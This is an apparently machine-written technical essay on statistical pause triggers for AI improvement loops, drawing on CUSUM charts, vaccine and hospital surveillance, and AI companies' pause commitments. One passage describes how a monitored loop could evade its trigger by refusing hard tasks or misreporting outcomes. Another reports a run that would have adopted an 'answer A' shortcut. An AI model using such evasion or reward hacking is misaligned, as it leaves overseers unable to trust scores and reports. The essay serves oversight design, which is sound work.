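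Later in March, Anthropic introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but kept deleting it at every later turn. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the bug. A suite that starts every item in a new session could not have detected it, however many items it contained. Two unrelated changes also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers have.

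In April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of the evaluations for two models, and withdrew the instruction.

If this means 3 percentage points, about 700 paired items would be enough to detect it at a disagreement rate of 10%, so the main obstacle was the coverage of the evaluations, not sample size. But a broader set of evaluations also produces more false findings. With 400 paired items per evaluation, a 3-point drop is 1.9 standard errors, and one or two of 50 unaffected evaluations would show a drop that large by chance. The matching result on a second model makes chance a less likely explanation here. Withdrawing one line of instructions is also easy, so Anthropic had little reason to wait for stronger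 evidence.

### A loop that aborts on any regression

In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes an improvement loop at Salesforce with a much stricter rule. The loop improves a generator that writes "skills", which are folders of instructions for AI agents. Once a week, it collects human reviewers' comments on recent skills, looks for repeated complaints, and edits the generator's instructions to address them. It runs only if reviewers have approved at least 15 new skills, and each cycle is limited to five improvements and 100 changed lines.

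Each edited generator then faces three kinds of test:

- Twenty queries check whether a generated skill activates when it should, with more than 80 other skills competing.
- A script applies 21 fixed rules about names and formats.
- Language models grade the quality of the generated instructions.

Any regression aborts the change, but the loop runs again the next week, so the rule is an acceptance gate rather than a pause trigger. A person also reviews every change that passes.

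Sechdeva doesn't say how large a fall in score counts as a regression. Suppose any fall counts, the loop runs the old and new versions once each, and both have a true pass rate of 95% on the 20 queries. The new version will then score lower about 34% of the time by chance. If the language models' grades are combined into one score that rarely ties, an equally good new version also has a 50% chance of getting a lower combined grade. Even if the script never raises a false alarm, the rule would abort about 67% of changes that make no difference.

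The rule would also sometimes miss serious damage. If the true pass rate on the queries fell from 95% to 85%, the new version would still score at least as high as the old one about 21% of the time. With about 110 queries per version instead of 20, a one-sided test could detect this fall about 80% of the time while limiting false alarms on the queries to 5%.

The loop applied changes in three of its first seven cycles. Three other cycles stopped before testing because there were too few new comments to act on. Three changes with no effect would all pass the assumed rule only about 4% of the time, which suggests that the actual rule is more lenient than the assumed one or that the changes were clear improvements.

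In the seventh cycle, human reviewers caught a problem that the stored instructions didn't cover. Salesforce had changed its formatting conventions, and reviewers of five skills complained about the same outdated guidance, which the loop then corrected. Reviewers' comments are a useful independent signal because they come from people outside the loop, but fewer comments don't always mean better skills, since reviewers may have become less careful.

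### Vaccine alarms and their confirmation

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a US network for studying side effects, has much more experience with false alarms. Klein (2023) describes it as a collaboration, begun in 1990, between the CDC and nine healthcare organisations. For new vaccines, its researchers update the data and repeat the analysis every week. They decide in advance which possible side effects to look for, then compare the number of cases with the number they would expect if the vaccine added no risk.

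The VSD's standard method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. If there have been c cases and the researchers expected μ, the evidence is

c log(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. With 10 cases where 4 were expected, for example, it is 3.2. This is the generalized likelihood ratio for counts. The researchers set the threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole planned period, which usually puts it between 3 and 4.

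A pause trigger needs a higher threshold than the VSD uses, partly because a regression can begin at any checkpoint, whereas a vaccine's added risk, if there is one, begins with the first doses. The VSD also tests each side effect at its own 5% level, while the 50 suites in the running example share one false-alarm budget.

Most of the vaccine monitoring system's alarms have been false. Global Vaccine Data Network's *Vaccine safety signals* reports that investigators confirmed only one of ten signals, a higher risk of febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Ten signals are too few to give a precise rate, and the true share of correct alarms could range from under 1% to about 45%.

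Chance alone probably does not explain the other nine. At a 5% level, researchers would have to monitor about 180 harmless combinations of vaccine and side effect to expect nine false alarms. A wrong baseline produces false alarms more easily. If the historical rate is 20% too low, the evidence against a harmless vaccine reaches about 3.5 after 150 cases, and collecting more data makes a false alarm more certain.

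Errors in medical records also affect monitoring. When researchers first analysed the new vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus, the test raised an alarm for immune thrombocytopenia, a blood disorder. They then read the records of 19 cases recorded in the three weeks after vaccination. In 15 of them, the disorder was not new or had begun before the vaccination.

The VSD can tolerate so many false alarms because a signal starts an investigation rather than automatically stopping vaccination. If nine in ten of a pause trigger's alarms were false, operators would halt the loop unnecessarily nine times for each real regression detected.

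### Bristol and Shipman

Data that could have triggered an alarm existed long before the Bristol Royal Infirmary stopped open-heart operations on children under one year old in 1995. Between 1991 and 1995, 41 of 143 such operations ended in death, or 29%, compared with about 11% at other English centres. Colleagues had raised concerns for years, but the hospital had no alarm rule in place.

A CUSUM designed to detect doubled odds of death would add 0.59 to its score after each death and subtract 0.11 after each survival. At Bristol's death rate, the score would rise by about 0.093 per operation and reach a threshold of 6.9 after roughly 75 operations, or two years. The same threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 operations before a false alarm, which is 28 years at Bristol's pace. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues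 applied a closely related test to Bristol's actual records from 1984 onwards and concluded that it could have raised an alarm once national figures for 1991 became available.

They also analysed the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered about 215 people between 1975 and 1998. The same method applied to the same deaths would have raised the alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group used to set the reference level.

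In both analyses, the researchers already knew which hospital and which doctor to examine, which a real monitor would not. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tested a more realistic system on 1,009 family doctors over seven years. Shipman crossed the threshold, but so did 32 others. The rule had a 5% false-alarm rate, so about 50 crossings would be unsurprising even if every doctor were innocent. Poor data or many patients in nursing homes could explain the high death rates of some of the others. If the same share of England's roughly 30,000 family doctors had crossed the threshold, investigators would have had about 1,000 cases to check.

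### CUSUM charts for every hospital

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to monitor many hospitals and outcomes at once. Analysts convert each result into a standardised score adjusted for the mix of patients, then run a CUSUM chart on each series of scores. They calculate a p-value for each chart from the distribution of CUSUM values at healthy hospitals, and use a false discovery rate procedure to select which charts to report.

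The scores also have to allow for ordinary differences between hospitals, which are larger than chance alone would produce. If healthy hospitals' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of the assumed 1, a limit of three standard errors will flag 2.3% of them each time instead of 0.13%, or 17 times as many. Day-to-day changes in the computing environment raise a pause trigger's false alarm rate in the same way.

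Controlling the false discovery rate in each round suits a regulator who investigates a list of suspicious results and lets the hospitals continue working. Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulation of a similar method showed that this approach is unsuitable for a rule that stops at the first report.

People can also be slow to act on correct alarms. In 2007, surveillance of English hospital deaths produced several alerts about the Mid Staffordshire trust, where investigators later found appalling emergency care. The trust initially blamed errors in how it had recorded patients' conditions. This was plausible, since such errors had explained many other alerts, but it took time to check, and the regulator did not open its full investigation until March 2008.

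### Adapting to the monitor

Operators of an improvement loop can check such explanations much faster, because they can run a frozen earlier version on the same items the same day. Nobody can repeat last year's operations with a different surgeon. The loop in the running example also produces 20,000 results a day, while Bristol performed about 36 of these operations a year. The same formulas for delay and false alarms apply to both, but the extra data lets the loop's operators set much stricter thresholds for the same delay in calendar time.

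In medical monitoring, the alarm threshold does not affect whether a patient survives. The same independence cannot be assumed for an AI improvement loop, which can adapt to what it learns about the trigger. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 checkpoints, established on medical data, therefore does not indicate how often a loop will evade the same rule.

Hospitals and doctors can adapt even if patients can't. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that hospitals and surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania responded to public report cards on heart surgery partly by choosing healthier patients. Risk adjustment is meant to remove the benefit of doing this, but it can only account for conditions that appear in the records.

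When operators monitor a loop on real use, it could improve its score in the same way, by refusing difficult tasks or handing them back to the user. The operators can prevent this by counting an unjustified refusal as a failure, or by separately charting how often the system declines to finish a task. They should also record the outcomes themselves instead of relying on the loop's reports. Shipman falsified his patients' medical records, but the retrospective charts used the number of deaths, which he could not change.

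## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

We have used an ARL of 1,000 in the running example without justifying it. The right figure depends on how harmful a needless pause is compared with a day of undetected damage. It also depends on what the operators do after an alarm, because a quick check on fresh items can rule out most false alarms before anyone halts the loop.

### A threshold from costs

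Let F be the cost of a false pause, such as idle computers and engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. Let D be the cost of each checkpoint during which a regression goes undetected, which is mostly work that people will have to redo. Regressions arrive at a rate of r per checkpoint, and each then produces I units of evidence per checkpoint. A trigger with an ARL of γ raises a false alarm about once every γ checkpoints and has a delay of about log γ/I, so the average cost per checkpoint is

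F/γ + rD(log γ)/I.

A higher γ lowers the first term and raises the second. The minimum is where the derivative, −F/γ² + rD/(Iγ), equals zero, which gives

γ = FI/(rD).

Suppose a false pause is as bad as ten days of undetected regression, one regression gets past the acceptance gate every 200 checkpoints, and each regression is a 2-point drop, for which I is 0.5. Then γ is 10 × 0.5 × 200 = 1,000.

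The table changes one input at a time, and its delays are for one suite. The last column is the share of all alarms that are false, or 1/(1 + FI/D).

| Case | Best ARL | Delay (checkpoints) | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 | 14 | 17% |
| A false pause costs 100 times D | 10,000 | 18 | 2% |
| A false pause costs the same as D | 100 | 9 | 67% |
| One regression every 30 checkpoints | 150 | 10 | 17% |
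| Regressions of 1 point instead of 2 | 250 | 44 | 44% |

When pauses do little harm, as in the third row, two out of three alarms from the best trigger are false. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is bad.

The inputs are guesses, but moderate errors in γ do little harm. In the base case, using an ARL of 500 or 2,000 instead of 1,000 raises the total cost by less than 4%. An ARL of 10,000 raises it by 18%, and an ARL of 100 raises it by 85%.

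With 50 suites, the delay rises to (log γ + log 50)/I. The extra term does not depend on γ, so the best overall ARL stays the same as long as r counts regressions in all suites. The gate affects the best ARL far more. About every two days, the greedy gate described earlier accepted a candidate that was 2 points worse, which would make the best ARL only 10. At that rate, new regressions arrive faster than the trigger can detect them, so the operators should fix the gate first.

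### The probability that something has gone wrong

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the date of the regression as random. In the notation used here, his criterion minimises

P(T ≤ ν) + λE[(T − ν)⁺],

the probability of a false alarm plus λ times the average delay. Here λ is D/F, or 0.1 in the base case. If a regression is equally likely to begin at every checkpoint, the best rule halts the loop when the probability that one has already begun reaches a limit b.

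Updating this probability takes two steps. If it was p yesterday, it is q = p + (1 − p)r before today's score arrives. With Λ as the likelihood ratio of today's score, it then becomes

qΛ/(qΛ + 1 − q).

For example, a score of 76% has a Λ of 4.5 and raises a probability of 10% to 34%. Halme and Koivunen show that halting when the probability reaches b keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1 − b.

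This gives almost the same threshold as the cost formula. When r is small, the odds of a regression are about r times the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so a statistic of 1,000 means odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. For the invented scores used earlier, the statistics on days 14 and 15 correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 92%.

A probability is easier to use than a running total when deciding whether to pause, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of r. If regressions really occur once every 2,000 checkpoints, a statistic of 1,000 means a probability of only 33%. The estimate has much less effect on detection speed. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations of a 1-point drop, with every rule calibrated to an ARL of 1,000, Shiryaev's rule performed much like Shiryaev–Roberts whether it assumed a change every 50 checkpoints or every 1,000.

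### When damage compounds

So far each day of delay has cost the same. In 1998 the engineer H. Vincent Poor studied a cost that grows by a factor β at every checkpoint, so that a delay of d checkpoints costs

1 + β + … + β^(d−1) = (β^d − 1)/(β − 1).

With β = 1.1, a delay of 14 checkpoints costs as much as 28 days at the initial rate, and a delay of 30 costs as much as 164. Poor proved that a small change to CUSUM minimises the worst-case average of this cost for a given ARL. For a 2-point drop, the recursion becomes

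Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁) + zₜ − ½ + log β.

The extra term is 0.095 when β is 1.1, which raises the cutoff below which a score counts as evidence of a regression from 79% to 79.2%. For normally distributed scores, this is the same rule as an ordinary CUSUM designed for a 1.6-point drop. It makes very long delays rarer and increases the average delay only slightly, because a CUSUM designed for a somewhat smaller drop is almost as fast.

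A delay penalty that grows as a regression continues also justifies a lower ARL. If the delay were always exactly log γ/I, the best ARL in the base case would fall from 1,000 to about 550 for β = 1.05 and about 345 for β = 1.1. Random variation in the delay lowers these figures further. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that a faster-growing penalty calls for an earlier alarm. It also shows that with a growing penalty, the probability of a regression is not enough to decide when to stop, because the penalty for waiting depends on how long the regression has lasted.

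Poor's cost seems to suit an improvement loop, because each accepted change builds on earlier ones and a damaged system may write worse tools or notes for its successors. But if the operators can return to an earlier version, each extra day of delay usually loses about one more day of work, so the daily loss is constant. Ordinary losses also have a limit, because a pass rate cannot fall below zero. β is very hard to estimate, and if it is above 1.65, the running total rises on average even for a healthy system, which makes the trigger little more than a timer.

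Poor's version is therefore best kept for suites that track damage a rollback cannot undo, such as a safety regression in a model that people already use or that produces training data for other models. A constant penalty is adequate for other suites.

### Confirming an alarm on fresh items

A trigger spreads its 20,000 daily items over 50 suites. After an alarm, the operators can concentrate on the suspect suite and compare the current version with the last known good version. If the two versions disagree on 10% of items, a paired test with 2,700 fresh items has a 5% chance of confirming a false alarm and a 95% chance of confirming a 2-point drop.

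If the charts raise a false alarm once every 50 checkpoints and the test confirms 5% of those alarms, a false pause occurs once every 1,000 checkpoints. The charts can therefore use a much lower threshold. In the table, the confirmation test takes one checkpoint, and the charts restart from zero if the test does not confirm the alarm.

| Rule for 50 suites | False pause every | Delay, 2-point drop | Delay, 1-point drop |
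|---|---|---|---|
| Charts with an ARL of 1,000, no confirmation | 1,000 checkpoints | 22 | 87 |
| Charts with an ARL of 50, 2,700 items to confirm | 1,000 checkpoints | 18 | 127 |
| Charts with an ARL of 50, 10,800 items to confirm | 1,000 checkpoints | about 17 | 67 |

The second row shows that a confirmation test can do harm. A test designed for a 2-point drop confirms a 1-point drop only half the time, and each failure to confirm resets the charts to zero. The operators should therefore design the test for the smallest drop that matters. That larger test needs only 21,600 runs across the two versions about once every 50 checkpoints, while routine monitoring uses a million runs over the same period.

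The confirmation items have to be new, and both versions have to run in the same environment on the same day, to avoid the problems with reused items and server changes described earlier.

The operators must fix the size of the test in advance and run it only once. If they could repeat it until no regression showed up, three attempts would raise the chance of missing a real 2-point drop from 5% to 14%.

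### Rolling back, halting and restarting

A full response can proceed in stages:

1. When a chart crosses its threshold, the loop stops accepting changes, and the operators run the confirmation test. With an ARL of 50, false alarms cost about one day of acceptances in 50.
2. If the test confirms the regression, the operators return to an earlier version and run the same test on it.
3. If the earlier version does not restore the score, or nobody can find the cause, they halt the whole loop.

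The operators must also set these stages in advance, so that the whole procedure remains a stopping time with a known false-alarm rate. For a safety suite, they should halt the loop first and keep it idle while they confirm the alarm, because a one-day halt does less harm than a safety regression that keeps spreading.

The charts can help operators choose the earlier version. The point where a CUSUM was last at zero is an estimate of when the regression began, and in the invented example it is correctly day 6. Such estimates are often several checkpoints off, so the operators should also test saved versions. If they can narrow the cause to 32 versions, they can search for it in five comparisons by testing the middle version and repeating this on the half that contains the fault. If each comparison is right 95% of the time, all five are right 77% of the time. This search works for a sudden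 drop, but a slow decline has no single cause, so the operators may have to return to the best retested version and lose many useful changes.

Restoring old model parameters is not enough if the loop has also changed the system's memories, tools or tests. Operators need saved copies of all of these, stored where the loop cannot edit them.

Restarting safely takes much more testing than confirming an alarm, because operators should first show that the loss is gone and check for damage the repair can do to other abilities. If the repaired version is as good as the reference, about 6,200 paired items give an 80% chance of showing that its loss on the suspicious suite is under 1 point. Showing that none of the 50 suites has lost 3 points takes about 2,500 items per suite, or 125,000 in total, if a healthy system is to pass every test 95% of the time.

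The operators should also be able to explain the alarm, ideally by reintroducing the suspected change and seeing the score fall again. If they find no cause but the large test shows no loss, they can treat the alarm as false and restart. They should keep the old reference level and threshold, since loosening either after an alarm would make the same regression harder to detect. The pause should not end automatically at a deadline, because the passage of time doesn't show that the problem has been fixed.

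### Stopping because gains have run out

A loop may also stop because it no longer finds improvements. An alarm from Yin and colleagues' detector means that progress has stalled, not that anything is broken. The detector counts the results of rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. When the gate rejects every candidate, the incumbent's score stays flat whether or not the candidates are close to succeeding.

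When the alarm goes off, the method also estimates when useful progress ended and returns the version from just before that point. On SearchQA, that was the version from round 1, three rounds before the alarm. On three benchmarks, stopping early used 48% to 92% fewer tokens than a full run. The detector never raised an alarm on a spreadsheet benchmark where the score kept rising, from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds.

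On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, the alarm came at round 8. A full run would have continued to round 16 and accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which scored well because "A" was often the correct answer.

The savings are convincing, but the evidence that stopping early does not reduce performance is weaker. For one benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4. The detector guarantees an ARL of only 20 rounds, which is far too low for a pause trigger but may be acceptable here. A mistaken stop loses only some possible gains, and the operators can restart the loop. The guarantee also assumes that the candidates have not adapted to the validation items, although each run reused one validation set.

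The two alarms need different responses. When gains run out, operators keep a good version and wait for a better proposer or new data, but after a regression they need to investigate and repair the system. A loop can also regress on one suite while still improving on another, so a detector for exhausted gains cannot replace a pause trigger.

### What companies have committed to

Companies' commitments to pause are more about dangerous capabilities and the pace of AI development than about falling test scores. But they also depend on uncertain measurements, so the same statistical requirements apply.

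Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with public goals, regular risk reports and its own judgement.

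One reason Anthropic gave was that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but its tests could not establish whether they had passed them. For biological weapons, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials had a detection delay longer than the time between models, so more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

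The other main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a major reason. Crossing it requires a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The company also promises to consider pausing in other cases.

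Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been difficult to put into practice. METR's estimate of how much the company's progress has sped up shows why, because its 95% interval includes values on both sides of 2. Even if METR's benchmarks measure exactly the kind of progress the policy refers to, the data don't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. A statistical rule would specify whether the central estimate or the lower limit of the interval has to reach 2.

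In late November 2026, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

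The waiting period has a fixed length regardless of test results, but it gives testers time. At the running example's rate of 400 items per suite a day, 14 days are enough to detect a loss of about 2.1 points on any of 50 suites, and 60 days are enough to detect a loss of about 1 point. A company could get the same precision sooner by testing more items a day, so the stronger reason for a long wait is that some faults appear only in extended use. Three of the seven regressions described earlier lasted more than 14 days.

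OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. To meet it, a model must either be a superhuman research agent or produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The second condition also has a long built-in detection delay. If "several months" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting it.

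The same critique proposes halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This rule is much clearer, but time horizon estimates are also uncertain, so it would still have to specify a level of confidence.

| Commitment | Condition | False-alarm rate | Detection delay | Who decides |
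|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Models replace its researchers, or AI progress doubles | None given | None given | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Any model that advances the frontier | Does not apply | Does not apply | Anthropic, which may lengthen it |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Superhuman research agent, or fivefold pace | None given | "Several months" | The threshold names nobody |

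Anthropic's policy is the clearest about who has authority. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve a decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. But nobody outside the company can overrule its judgement that a threshold has not been crossed.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation that began a project on self-improving AI in 2026, found no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards. Thresholds based on configuration could avoid sampling error, because operators can see directly whether, for example, a person approves each change. They would determine which loops need a pause trigger,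 but not when the trigger should halt them.

### Automatic pauses and human judgement

An automatic pause acts as fast as the loop runs, and nobody needs the courage to order it. People who want a project to succeed can nearly always find an innocent explanation for a bad score. If they wrongly dismiss 30% of correct alarms and the charts then restart from zero, the average delay in responding to a 2-point drop in one of 50 suites rises from 22 checkpoints to 31. Commitments that people can revise also lose credibility. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers believe the company broke its promises in February.

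The case for human judgement is that thresholds become outdated and tests miss things. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often. A fixed rule also cannot account for a worthwhile trade between two abilities or a kind of harm nobody thought to measure. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

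These arguments apply to different kinds of pause. Halting one loop for a few days costs little, is reversible, and gives competitors little advantage, so the argument about competition barely applies. Halting a company's development for months costs far more, so the cost formula requires a much higher threshold, and few companies' suites measure the relevant danger well enough to reach it reliably. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable but supports legal speed limits on self-improvement.

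For a single loop, it is best to pause automatically and let only people end the pause. Anyone responsible for safety should also be able to halt the loop without waiting for an alarm, which can shorten the delay but adds some false pauses. Only someone who is not judged on the loop's progress should be able to restart it, and that person should record the reason and the evidence. Operators can then count how often people wrongly overrode an alarm, and include the resulting delays in the trigger's real detection delay.
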